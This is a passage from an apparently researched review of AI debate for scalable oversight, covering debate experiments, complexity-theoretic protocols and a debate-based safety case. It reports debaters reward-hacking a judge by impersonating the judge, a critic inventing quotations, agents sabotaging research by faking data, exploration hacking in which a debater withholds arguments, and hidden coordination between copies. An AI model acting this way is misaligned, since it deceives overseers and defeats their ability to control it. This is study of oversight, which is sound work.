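| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
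| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verified the answer less often once a critic had spoken. The difference in problem-solving ability between critic and judge does not explain which pairings benefited. The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong answers, such as a program that failed on an input the critic had found.

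Elasky and colleagues derived this condition from the same five pairings it explains, so those pairings cannot confirm it. But the researchers propose measuring both parts of the condition before anyone relies on debate, which would make it possible to predict the result for a sixth pairing. The honest-equilibrium claim still stands, but only for judges who check and critics who are better informed.

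It is uncertain how far the advantage lasts as models improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with greater general ability did better in debates about questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Elasky and colleagues summarise the paper's wider comparison as showing that debate did best of four kinds of oversight, but that every kind succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The experiments also assumed that the debaters would really argue against each other, which two copies of one model might not do.

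### Training the debaters

All but one of the experiments so far used models without training them to debate, so the judge's accuracy is only indirect evidence about the strategies that training would produce. Even if honest debaters win 84% of the time, dishonest ones might have a better strategy that they haven't found. Another limitation of most of these experiments, as of the 2018 pixel experiment, is that the researchers decided who would lie.

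*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

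Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob into about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak, which matters because someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

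At its best, Alice's accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when the developers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate thus closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The researchers had trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch of examples improved Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. It is a less likely explanation for another result. When they weakened the judge, giving Alice a chance to answer Bob's criticism made the judge's verdicts more reliable than a debate that ended with Bob.

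It is harder to say whether the two players reached an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues played versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training against each other. After about 40% of training, neither player seemed to improve consistently against nearby versions of the other, and their strategies did not cycle. This is what one would expect near an equilibrium, but the comparison covers only strategies that arose during training.

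Any equilibrium that training reached was dishonest. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out real gaps in Alice's reasoning and to complain about supposed ambiguities in the question. When the judge was weakened, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Some versions of his instructions required him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them because he gained only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The 2018 rules, by contrast, allowed both debaters to give the same answer.

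Early trials without a word limit went much worse. Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms, and because the judge favoured length, he soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left Bob too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues concluded that models trained by debate will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time, also saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

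These results count against the claim that both debaters argue honestly at equilibrium, at least with this judge and these rules. They are more favourable to the other part of the claim, that the correct answer wins, which may be enough for someone who wants a model that gives correct answers and never intends to use Bob. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her, and he learned only slowly. The same model learned quickly when they rewarded it only for recognising correct solutions, which suggests that knowing the truth was easier than getting a weak judge to accept it.

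They also tried to train a model to deceive less, starting with an Alice instructed to produce wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction as well, and Alice ended up nearly as accurate as usual. Much the same happened in training without Bob, although debate led to higher accuracy. This is weak evidence about alignment, because a model that ignores an instruction to lie when lying reduces its reward might still lie when lying increases it.

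### Does the critic have to learn?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether both debaters need to improve together, using a substitute for training that took less compute. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They could then imitate a better-trained debater by favouring the solutions, or criticisms, that scored well.

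Suppose that someone draws n solutions at random from the N available, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the best. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of ending up with the one ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above r, and the second, which is subtracted, is the chance that everything drawn ranks below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The same formula with the ranking reversed is used to select the criticisms that hurt Alice most.

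Strengthening Alice against the judge alone made her less accurate on programming problems, though the judge gave her higher scores. Adding a critic corrected this. Strengthening the critic as well made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task, so nearly all the benefit came from adding an ordinary critic with suitable instructions.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, called it essential to train the critic together with the model it criticizes. In their early trials, a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. Their experiment is more realistic than Arcadia Alignment's because it changed the models' weights over many steps. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit, and the group accepted that a stronger critic may matter once Alice has learned to fool an ordinary one. The disagreement matters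 because if an untrained critic is enough, debate may be useful for reasons unrelated to equilibrium.

### Debates without decomposition

In the 2018 theory, more turns let the judge settle harder questions, but in the experiments their effects were uneven. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns made little difference. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and measured no change in the judge's performance. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal improved results on programming and grid puzzles but worsened them on formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, giving Alice more room to think alone worked better than adding a critic or a rebuttal.

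None of this refutes the factored cognition hypothesis, because the debaters were not breaking claims down. A rebuttal that repeats or defends an argument does not bring the judge closer to something they can check. Anthropic (2023) explicitly left decomposition out of its debate experiments. The judge assesses the whole argument, with no tree of claims and no single point that decides the verdict. The company expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions take far more work to settle and others perhaps impossible. Reports of improved judge accuracy from such experiments therefore do not support the hypothesis. Arcadia Alignment has said it wants to study rules that encourage debaters to split a problem into simpler claims.

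Guan and Hou (2026) did make splitting part of the game in *When Debate Fails*. A prover breaks a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller ones, an estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover picks one to break down further. A stronger model checks the last claim. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%.

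Guan and Hou write that their results should not count as a refutation of the method, and attribute them to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because their models had only one to eight billion parameters and their debates were shallow. Because the prover barely learned, the experiment also doesn't show which strategies training would favour. The incoherent breakdowns are more relevant to the search version of the hypothesis, because the prover could not find useful sub-claims, though a larger model might.

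## 2023 to 2026: decomposability becomes a condition of the theorems

The game that Guan and Hou tried to train comes from a line of theory that began in 2023, when Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras looked for guarantees about debaters with limited computing power. The 2018 theorem had assumed unlimited power, and the obfuscated arguments of 2020 had shown how debate can fail without it. Most theorems since then deal with this problem by covering only questions that a debater can break down in a specified way.

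### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats an AI system's work as a long computation, some of whose steps consult human judgement. The honest debater should need little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay the same however long the computation is. If a model drafts contracts, a person should have to read no more sentences of a long contract than of a short one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that a protocol can achieve both aims for any computation that people could judge correctly by answering questions about its steps. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this holds even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power than the honest one.

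Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob checks each step in turn, which takes him about as long as it took her, and stops the debate when he finds one he disputes. The judge rules only on that step. Alice can't hide an error, because every step is written out and small enough for Bob to check.

People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the proof also covers judgements that vary at random. For these judgements, Alice states a probability for each step, and a random number decides the outcome. If she could choose that number, she could steer the computation, a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. In the new protocol, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, the result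 is too.

When Bob disputes a probability, the judge consults people repeatedly and compares their answers with Alice's figure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants, so the number of samples the judge needs can be calculated. It depends on K, a measure of how much the final answer shifts when the human judgements are slightly off. If K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. This number is constant in that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but nobody could pay for that many samples. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far larger than practice requires.

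The theorem for variable judgements holds only if K is limited, so even in 2023 the guarantee required arguments that tolerate small errors. It also required Alice to write the argument out in full. For a large program, this would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues later called a significant sacrifice. Barnes and Christiano had reached the same limit in 2020. The new theorem gave a formal guarantee for the questions that remained, but it did not recover any that Barnes and Christiano had given up.

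### Treating people as a black box

Theorists already knew that in an interactive proof, a single powerful but untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The checker turns the disputed computation into algebra and tests it at random points, so she needs access to the program itself.

Because nobody can write down the program behind human judgement, the theory treats people as an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. A result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult an oracle. Holland and colleagues cite Irving and Simon Marshall for the 2025 requirement that oversight protocols relativise. A theorem without an oracle can make a method look much more powerful than it is when some of the steps depend on people. The theorem about interactive proofs does not relativise, but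 debate can, because an opponent who can consult the same people does the checking that the judge can't.

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi use one prover instead of two. They object that debate may unrealistically assume two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their protocols work for computations that consult an oracle, but only if the computation tolerates errors in a small share of the oracle's answers or the oracle has a special algebraic structure. There is little reason to expect human judgement to have such a structure, so for oversight the first condition matters. Their method therefore also requires arguments that survive some errors, even though it has no opponent.

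### Making Alice find the flaw

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to arguments too long to write out, with prover-estimator debate. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one and would probably fail. In the new protocol, he only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

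Bob gives every sub-claim 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can still be certain that the main claim is false, because the rules let him say that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is wrong without identifying it. A flaw that nobody can find therefore counts against Alice.

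Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her gains from a false claim as small as anyone likes. They construct him by adjusting his estimates whenever Alice has a way to tell them apart from the truth, so that it no longer works, and they show that these corrections must end. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so developers would have to find a suitable Bob by training.

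He also needs more computing power than Alice. The proof's bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 64 with two sub-claims and over a billion with ten. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the difference in computing power as an open problem.

The rules must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. He might call a true claim false and then give sensible estimates for its parts, so she earns a reward whenever she correctly predicts which way his latest estimates will contradict his earlier one. In the last round people judge the remaining claim directly. The rewards grow each round, for example from 1/64 to 1/16, 1/4 and 1. At some point Bob must give truthful estimates or the people judging will contradict him, and Alice then gains more than she lost through his earlier lies.

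### Stable decompositions

This protection fails for some true claims. Suppose Alice honestly rests a claim on 100 sub-claims, all of which are true and all of which the argument needs. Bob lies that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 99% probability of being true. By his account the main claim is certainly false, yet his estimate for each sub-claim is only one percentage point from the truth, so Alice has almost nothing to win. An honest Bob would give the same estimates if Alice had hidden one error among the 100, so the protocol can't distinguish the two arguments and rejects both.

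The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable decompositions. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the verdict has at most a probability

ρε

of being wrong. In the example, errors of 1% are enough to make the verdict wrong with certainty, so ρ is 100. A claim that rests on overlapping evidence has a much lower ρ. To defend a program, Alice would have to supply enough tests that the case for it survives doubts about any one of them.

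An honest Bob doesn't need stability, because he can defeat a false claim however Alice splits it up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the condition as necessary for the protocol's usefulness but not for its safety. Alice needs only one stable decomposition, so bad ones do no harm if she can find a good one.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the others, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had guarded against errors in their 2023 proof for variable judgements by writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every inference. Such a check can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not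 that real questions fit those definitions.

### How little the judge has to read

A separate paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026), returns to debaters with unlimited computing power and measures the judge's time by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. For example, in a computation of about a million elementary steps, each combining two earlier results, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, then the result of that step and the two results it combines, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

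They extend this method to every problem that debate can settle in polynomial time. For a question of n bits, the judge needs to read only a constant multiple of log₂ n bits, and she needs at least log₂ n if the answer depends on every bit of the question. They estimate about 20 bits for a question of a million bits. The multiple makes some difference. If the judge's own checking procedure took n³ steps, the same method would require 63 bits, which is still very few.

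The result shows that reading time need not limit debate if the debaters can locate their disagreement, as debaters with unlimited computing power always can. It also connects debate to an old problem about how large a circuit must be to compute a given function. Work on that problem could drift away from the programme's original questions, as Lakatos argued Carnap's programme had. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the practical questions first in their list of open problems, including what happens to the result when debaters have limited computing power and when some steps depend on human values.

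### Checking papers at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the questions that prover-estimator debate can handle. In their example, an AI system carries out a social science research project, and Alice defends the system's claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

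If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the debate continues about that paper. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least 17 in 66 (about 26%). He doesn't need to know which papers she misreported, or even to have read them. But if Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single misreport could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50. The new rules let him object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately.

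Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which they also write as ρ. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors large enough to reverse the verdict add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total,

ρ = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, the sub-claims she got wrong are enough to reverse the verdict, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

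The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the claim also depends on one dataset being accurate. An error about the dataset alone would overturn the claim, so the dataset gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises to about 4.9. Bob should then check the dataset about a fifth of the time and a random paper otherwise.

If the chosen sub-claim is too hard to judge, Alice splits it in turn. When every split has sensitivity ρ and there are d levels, Bob ends on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table assumes that each of three levels is a majority vote among 99 sub-claims, with the same margin every time.

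| Sub-claims out of 99 that Alice says are true | Fewest errors if the verdict is false | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's chance of catching her at depth three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 1 in 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 1 in 163 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 1 in 771 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |

With ρ rounded up to 4, as in the paper, one debate has a one in 4³ = 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 191 debates would catch it 95% of the time. The complete tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Prover-estimator debate could not have handled this example, since its bound on Bob's size would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷.

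If every step of an argument has to be right, however, the sensitivity equals the number of steps, and random checks save no work. For Barnes and Christiano's argument of 1,000 steps, halved ten times, ρ is 2 at each level, so Bob's odds of finding an error are no better than they were in 2020. The new protocol does not help anyone find such an error. It can avoid the search only if Alice can make a case in which no single error would matter so much.

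### Two kinds of equilibrium

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, a concept from game theory. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it before replying. The leader therefore chooses the strategy that does best against the follower's best reply. If one player in rock-paper-scissors had to announce a move first, the other could always win, but the winning reply would depend on the move announced.

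Bob is the follower in prover-estimator debate, and the estimates that protect him depend on what Alice can notice. If her strategy changes, he may need new estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates against a well-prepared opponent.

A dominant strategy, by contrast, is best for a player whatever the other does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob always calculates the weights and picks a sub-claim at random, whatever strategy Alice uses. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions.

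The averaging makes the earlier theorem demanding. Suppose developers want Alice to be right at least 95% of the time, with ρ equal to 4 and three levels. The theorem, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state it, then allows at most one question in 25,600 to lack a stable decomposition, and at most one in 25,600 to have sub-questions that Alice can't answer. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256, so rare but large losses on other questions could cancel it out.

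Even a dominant strategy doesn't give both sides a reason to be honest. As in the 2018 game, Bob gains nothing by honesty when Alice is right and argues well. If she is wrong and he knows which paper she misreported, he would do better to name it than to pick one at random. Li and colleagues prove that random picking is good enough for Bob against any false claim, provided the debate is repeated often enough.

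Holland and colleagues add that debaters can pursue other aims even when the verdict is correct. In their example, a debater could honestly win a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. In the 2023 protocol, Alice can shift all her probabilities slightly in one direction without losing more often, and over a long debate the shifts can reveal a good deal about a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge a drift that persists over many steps, though this would mean more work for the judge. The honest-equilibrium claim therefore does not ensure that two debaters who say nothing false will tell the judge what she would most want to know.

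### A limit on every protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it. This holds even for an imaginary checker who sees the whole tree of sub-claims, has help from an honest Bob, and may question Alice as much as she likes. Every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, and each claim at the bottom requires asking people a different question.

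Suppose that Alice's answer is right and that the checker puts m questions to people. The proof shows that there is some set of claims at the bottom of the tree which, if they were false, would reverse the answer, and which she has at most a probability of

m/ρᵈ

of asking about. Now imagine that people's judgements were different on exactly those claims. The correct answer would be the opposite, but unless the checker asked about one of them, everything she saw would be the same and so would her verdict. To be right 95% of the time in both situations, she needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human judgements. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is 58. The protocol's 191 debates use one human judgement each, so it costs about three times this minimum.

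The bound applies to a particular tree, and a better decomposition of the same question might take less work to check. But if the question has no stable decomposition, changing the rules of debate won't help. For most of the programme's history, researchers could blame the rules when debate failed, as Barnes and colleagues did repeatedly in 2019 and 2020, but they can no longer do so within this framework.

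Li and colleagues respond that further progress requires relaxing the assumption that human judgement is a black box, though they doubt that anyone could apply the methods of interactive proofs, which would in effect mean reading the code of human judgement. They also wonder whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In Lakatos's terms, they look for the next revision in the protective belt, as the negative heuristic requires, and don't suggest giving up decomposition.

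### Lemma incorporation

The history of these theorems resembles Lakatos's history of Euler's formula. The 2018 proof assumed that Bob could recognise every false step. Obfuscated arguments were a counterexample to that assumption, so researchers added conditions to the theorem to exclude them. The first condition was that Alice write out the whole argument, and a later one was that she find a stable decomposition. The definitions in "Proofs and Refutations" keep changing as the characters discover what their proofs need, and the definition of stability changed between 2025 and 2026 for the same reason.

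Like the restriction on Euler's formula, the conditions also exclude some cases where the conclusion is true. Requiring stability excludes sound arguments that depend on every step, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope debaters can formalize mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

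The theorems now require a version of the factored cognition hypothesis. In Li and colleagues' theorem, Alice must be able to find a tree of sub-claims and answer each correctly. A single human judgement must settle each claim at the bottom, and no split may be too sensitive to error. Harth's existence version required only that a tree with checkable claims at the bottom exists. The debates of 2020 suggested that this isn't enough for debaters with limited power, and the newer theorems specify what must be added. They don't require the judge to find the tree, so debate still avoids the search version that amplification needs. None of them is about amplification, which has no opponent to expose a bad decomposition.

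Stating the hypothesis as a condition opens it to criticism, because a critic can argue that a particular question doesn't meet it. The work has also produced results it wasn't designed to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced stability to stop Bob from cheating an honest Alice with many small lies. Stability turned out to be the same as fractional block sensitivity, which mathematicians had already studied for other reasons, and this led to the simpler protocol and the lower bound. Li and colleagues also show that the tolerance for errors required in *How to Avoid Debate* is a special case of low sensitivity. A condition that comes up in both approaches is less likely to be a patch for a single proof. These successes are theoretical, however, and would hold even if no important question had a stable decomposition.

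### Whether important questions meet the condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assert that stability will hold, with a small ρ, wherever people reach the truth by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, where the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies prove worthless. Li and colleagues add that people should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. That may be a good reason to reject unstable arguments, but it doesn't show that stable ones are available, and neither paper measures how often they are.

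The examples are also stable only at the top level. The claim that most papers support a conclusion may not depend on any one paper, but a given paper's soundness may depend on its data, its code and its choice of statistical test, and a serious fault in any of these could be enough to make the paper unsound. Suppose that each paper's soundness rests on 20 such points, and each of those on 20 more. Bob's chance of reaching an error could then fall from one in four to one in 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600. (The 20s are invented, but most research has some steps like this.) To keep the sensitivity low, Alice would need independent support at every level, such as a second dataset or a replication, which often won't exist.

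Older experiments on people offer some indirect evidence, most of it discouraging. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long and fragile. Ought's rule for film reviews required every step to pass, which is the most sensitive rule possible, and most of the true claims failed it. But some of those claims rested on many small hints, and a rule that added up the hints might have been stable if judges could have recognised each hint out of context.

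Researchers could now measure this directly. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob calculates ρ every time Alice splits a claim, so an experiment with trained models would show how often she can keep it low and still defend the right answer. Prover-estimator debate offers another test because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, Alice's average payoff will stay below a known threshold if the debaters can't find stable breakdowns into questions they can answer. A low payoff could also mean that training had failed for some other reason, as it apparently did when Guan and Hou's prover barely learned. But if well-trained debaters repeatedly fell short of the threshold on questions about drug safety or the security of a large program, for example, defenders of the hypothesis would find it hard to attribute the failure to the debate rules.

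## 2025 and 2026: the human judge who is assumed to be right

Every debate theorem since 2018 ends with a question small enough to put to a person, and the proof counts the person's answer as correct. Li and colleagues write human judgement as a function,

O: {0, 1}ⁿ → {0, 1},

which takes a question written in n bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A claim at the bottom of Alice's tree is true if O returns 1 for the matching question. Nothing else about the world enters the proof, so the "correct" answer to the main question is whatever follows from people's answers to the small ones.

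Theorists assume the human judge is right because many tasks have no other standard of correctness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a model drafting a law or a contract. Whether a clause covers a certain case depends on how people interpret it or, in the worst case, how a court does. No program can settle that, but proving a theorem requires a definite answer.

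### What the oracle leaves out

People make consistent mistakes as well as random ones. The repeated sampling in the 2023 protocol removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If each person has a 60% chance of getting a certain question wrong, a majority of 101 people will get it wrong about 98% of the time.

People's answers also depend on wording. They may approve of a treatment when told that it saves 90 patients in 100, but reject it when told that 10 in 100 die. The oracle treats these as two different questions, so it can answer yes to one and no to the other, and both answers count as correct. The debaters write the claims, so they can look for the wording that gets the answer they need.

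The oracle returns an answer even to questions on which people have no settled view, such as whether a line of research is promising. If its answers are random, it answers yes half the time whether everyone is unsure or half of people are certain of yes and half are certain of no. A person who has just read a persuasive argument may also answer the next question differently, but the oracle won't, because it has no memory.

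### The tree behind the debate

Even if people answer the small questions well, someone has to argue that the final answer is true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) does so using an imaginary computation called M. M produces every possible argument and counterargument, follows each one to the end, and has a human judge, or a model that simulates one, decide every path. This would take too much computation to run. A debate follows only one path, but if both sides play well it should reach nearly the same verdict as M. The debating model's answers are then mostly true, provided that M's are.

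Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe M as "hypothesised to produce correct output". HCH plays a similar role in amplification, where training approximates a tree that nobody can run. Irving drew the parallel in a forum comment, describing amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of a huge computation. He split the safety argument into two questions: whether every slightly disturbed version of that computation is safe, and whether training produces one of them. Consistent human bias can make some of those versions unsafe, however well training goes.

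The premise about M therefore includes part of the claim that HCH is aligned, but it is more modest. People in HCH write the sub-questions and combine the answers, while in M they only judge what the debaters have written. M includes an opponent's objections, which may expose persuasive falsehoods that could spread through HCH. M only has to be right on most questions in AI research, and Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. Christiano first offered HCH as a definition of a person's enlightened judgement, which no experiment could contradict. Buhl and colleagues instead ask how far people's answers depart from reality.

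M also lacks one of HCH's intended advantages, which was that someone who shared Hugh's aims would handle every piece of the work. In M, people see only the ends of the branches, so their good intentions can't shape the rest of the argument. Any safety M provides has to come from the truth of its answers.

### From the debate game to a datacentre

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, where it might spend 12 hours on a job that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises the developers but can't run code. Buhl and colleagues mainly examine the danger that the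 agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

The argument has four steps. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game. Near any such equilibrium, the agent's error rate is at most ε′. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher bound, ε. Finally, an agent with an error rate that low can't do unacceptable harm.

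The last step depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and it needs 30 bad actions to ruin a paper without anyone noticing. If the bad actions are independent, it will reach 30 in about one run in five million. But the same average of ten per run could also come from 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, so they need the runs to be isolated from one another. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

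Buhl and colleagues also list possible objections to each premise, and leave some of the boxes for evidence in their diagrams blank.

| Premise | Evidence a developer might offer | Gap that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an equilibrium | Rewards have levelled off | Debaters may be avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| Debate gives nearly the same verdicts as M | A mathematical proof | No evidence yet that small errors leave M's verdicts unchanged |
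| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Some knowledge may not fit this form |
| People judge the small questions well | Trial debates | It is unclear how much bias is acceptable |
| The simulated judge matches people | Tests showing that it is unable to deceive | A very capable judge may not pass |
| Errors stay rare in use | Continued training | This fails where a few errors could do great harm |

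Buhl and colleagues call the first gap exploration hacking. A debater might deliberately withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, so training never rewards the counterargument. The rewards then level off, which looks to the developers like an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, such as training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed to see whether the opponent's reward falls, but they say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee. They are also unsure that ordinary training can find an equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence comes from games small enough to write out as a table of strategies, and debate is too large for that.

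The premise about step-by-step argument is close to the factored cognition hypothesis. Buhl and colleagues worry that researchers know some things only from having seen many examples, and that their sense of which experiments are worth running may be hard to defend by deduction. They are more worried that people could be led to accept false claims. As in the 2019 iceberg debate, a debater might switch between two senses of a term, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim won't notice. Cross-examination was the answer then, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, doesn't include it, so the rules its designers adopted to deal with obfuscated arguments no longer deal with ambiguity.

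Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may have other biases on questions whose answers nobody knows. Checking for known biases would miss unknown ones. They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques" and present it as a guide to what researchers should work on.

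### Mistakes in unknown places

Later in May 2025, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considered what debate could do if people are consistently wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. He assumed only that such questions are rare. If μ is a distribution over questions, then

Pr(people are wrong about x) ≤ ε

for a question x drawn at random from μ.

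His remedy lets Bob mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any he likes.

In the 2018 game of counting primes, a judge who wrongly believed that 91 is prime would let Alice win with a count of 32 primes below 128. If ε is 1%, Bob can mark one of the 128 numbers. He marks 91, says that it isn't prime, and defeats her. But even if the judge makes no mistakes and Alice is honest, Bob can mark 97, which is prime, and deny that it is, making her correct count of 31 look one too high. She can no longer defend any exact count. To be safe from one mistake by the judge and one mark by Bob, she has to make a looser claim, such as that there are between 29 and 33 primes.

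Irving concluded that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds even if humans answer a fraction ε of the questions wrongly. This resembles the stability condition in the later theorems, except that the errors are in human answers at the bottom of the tree.

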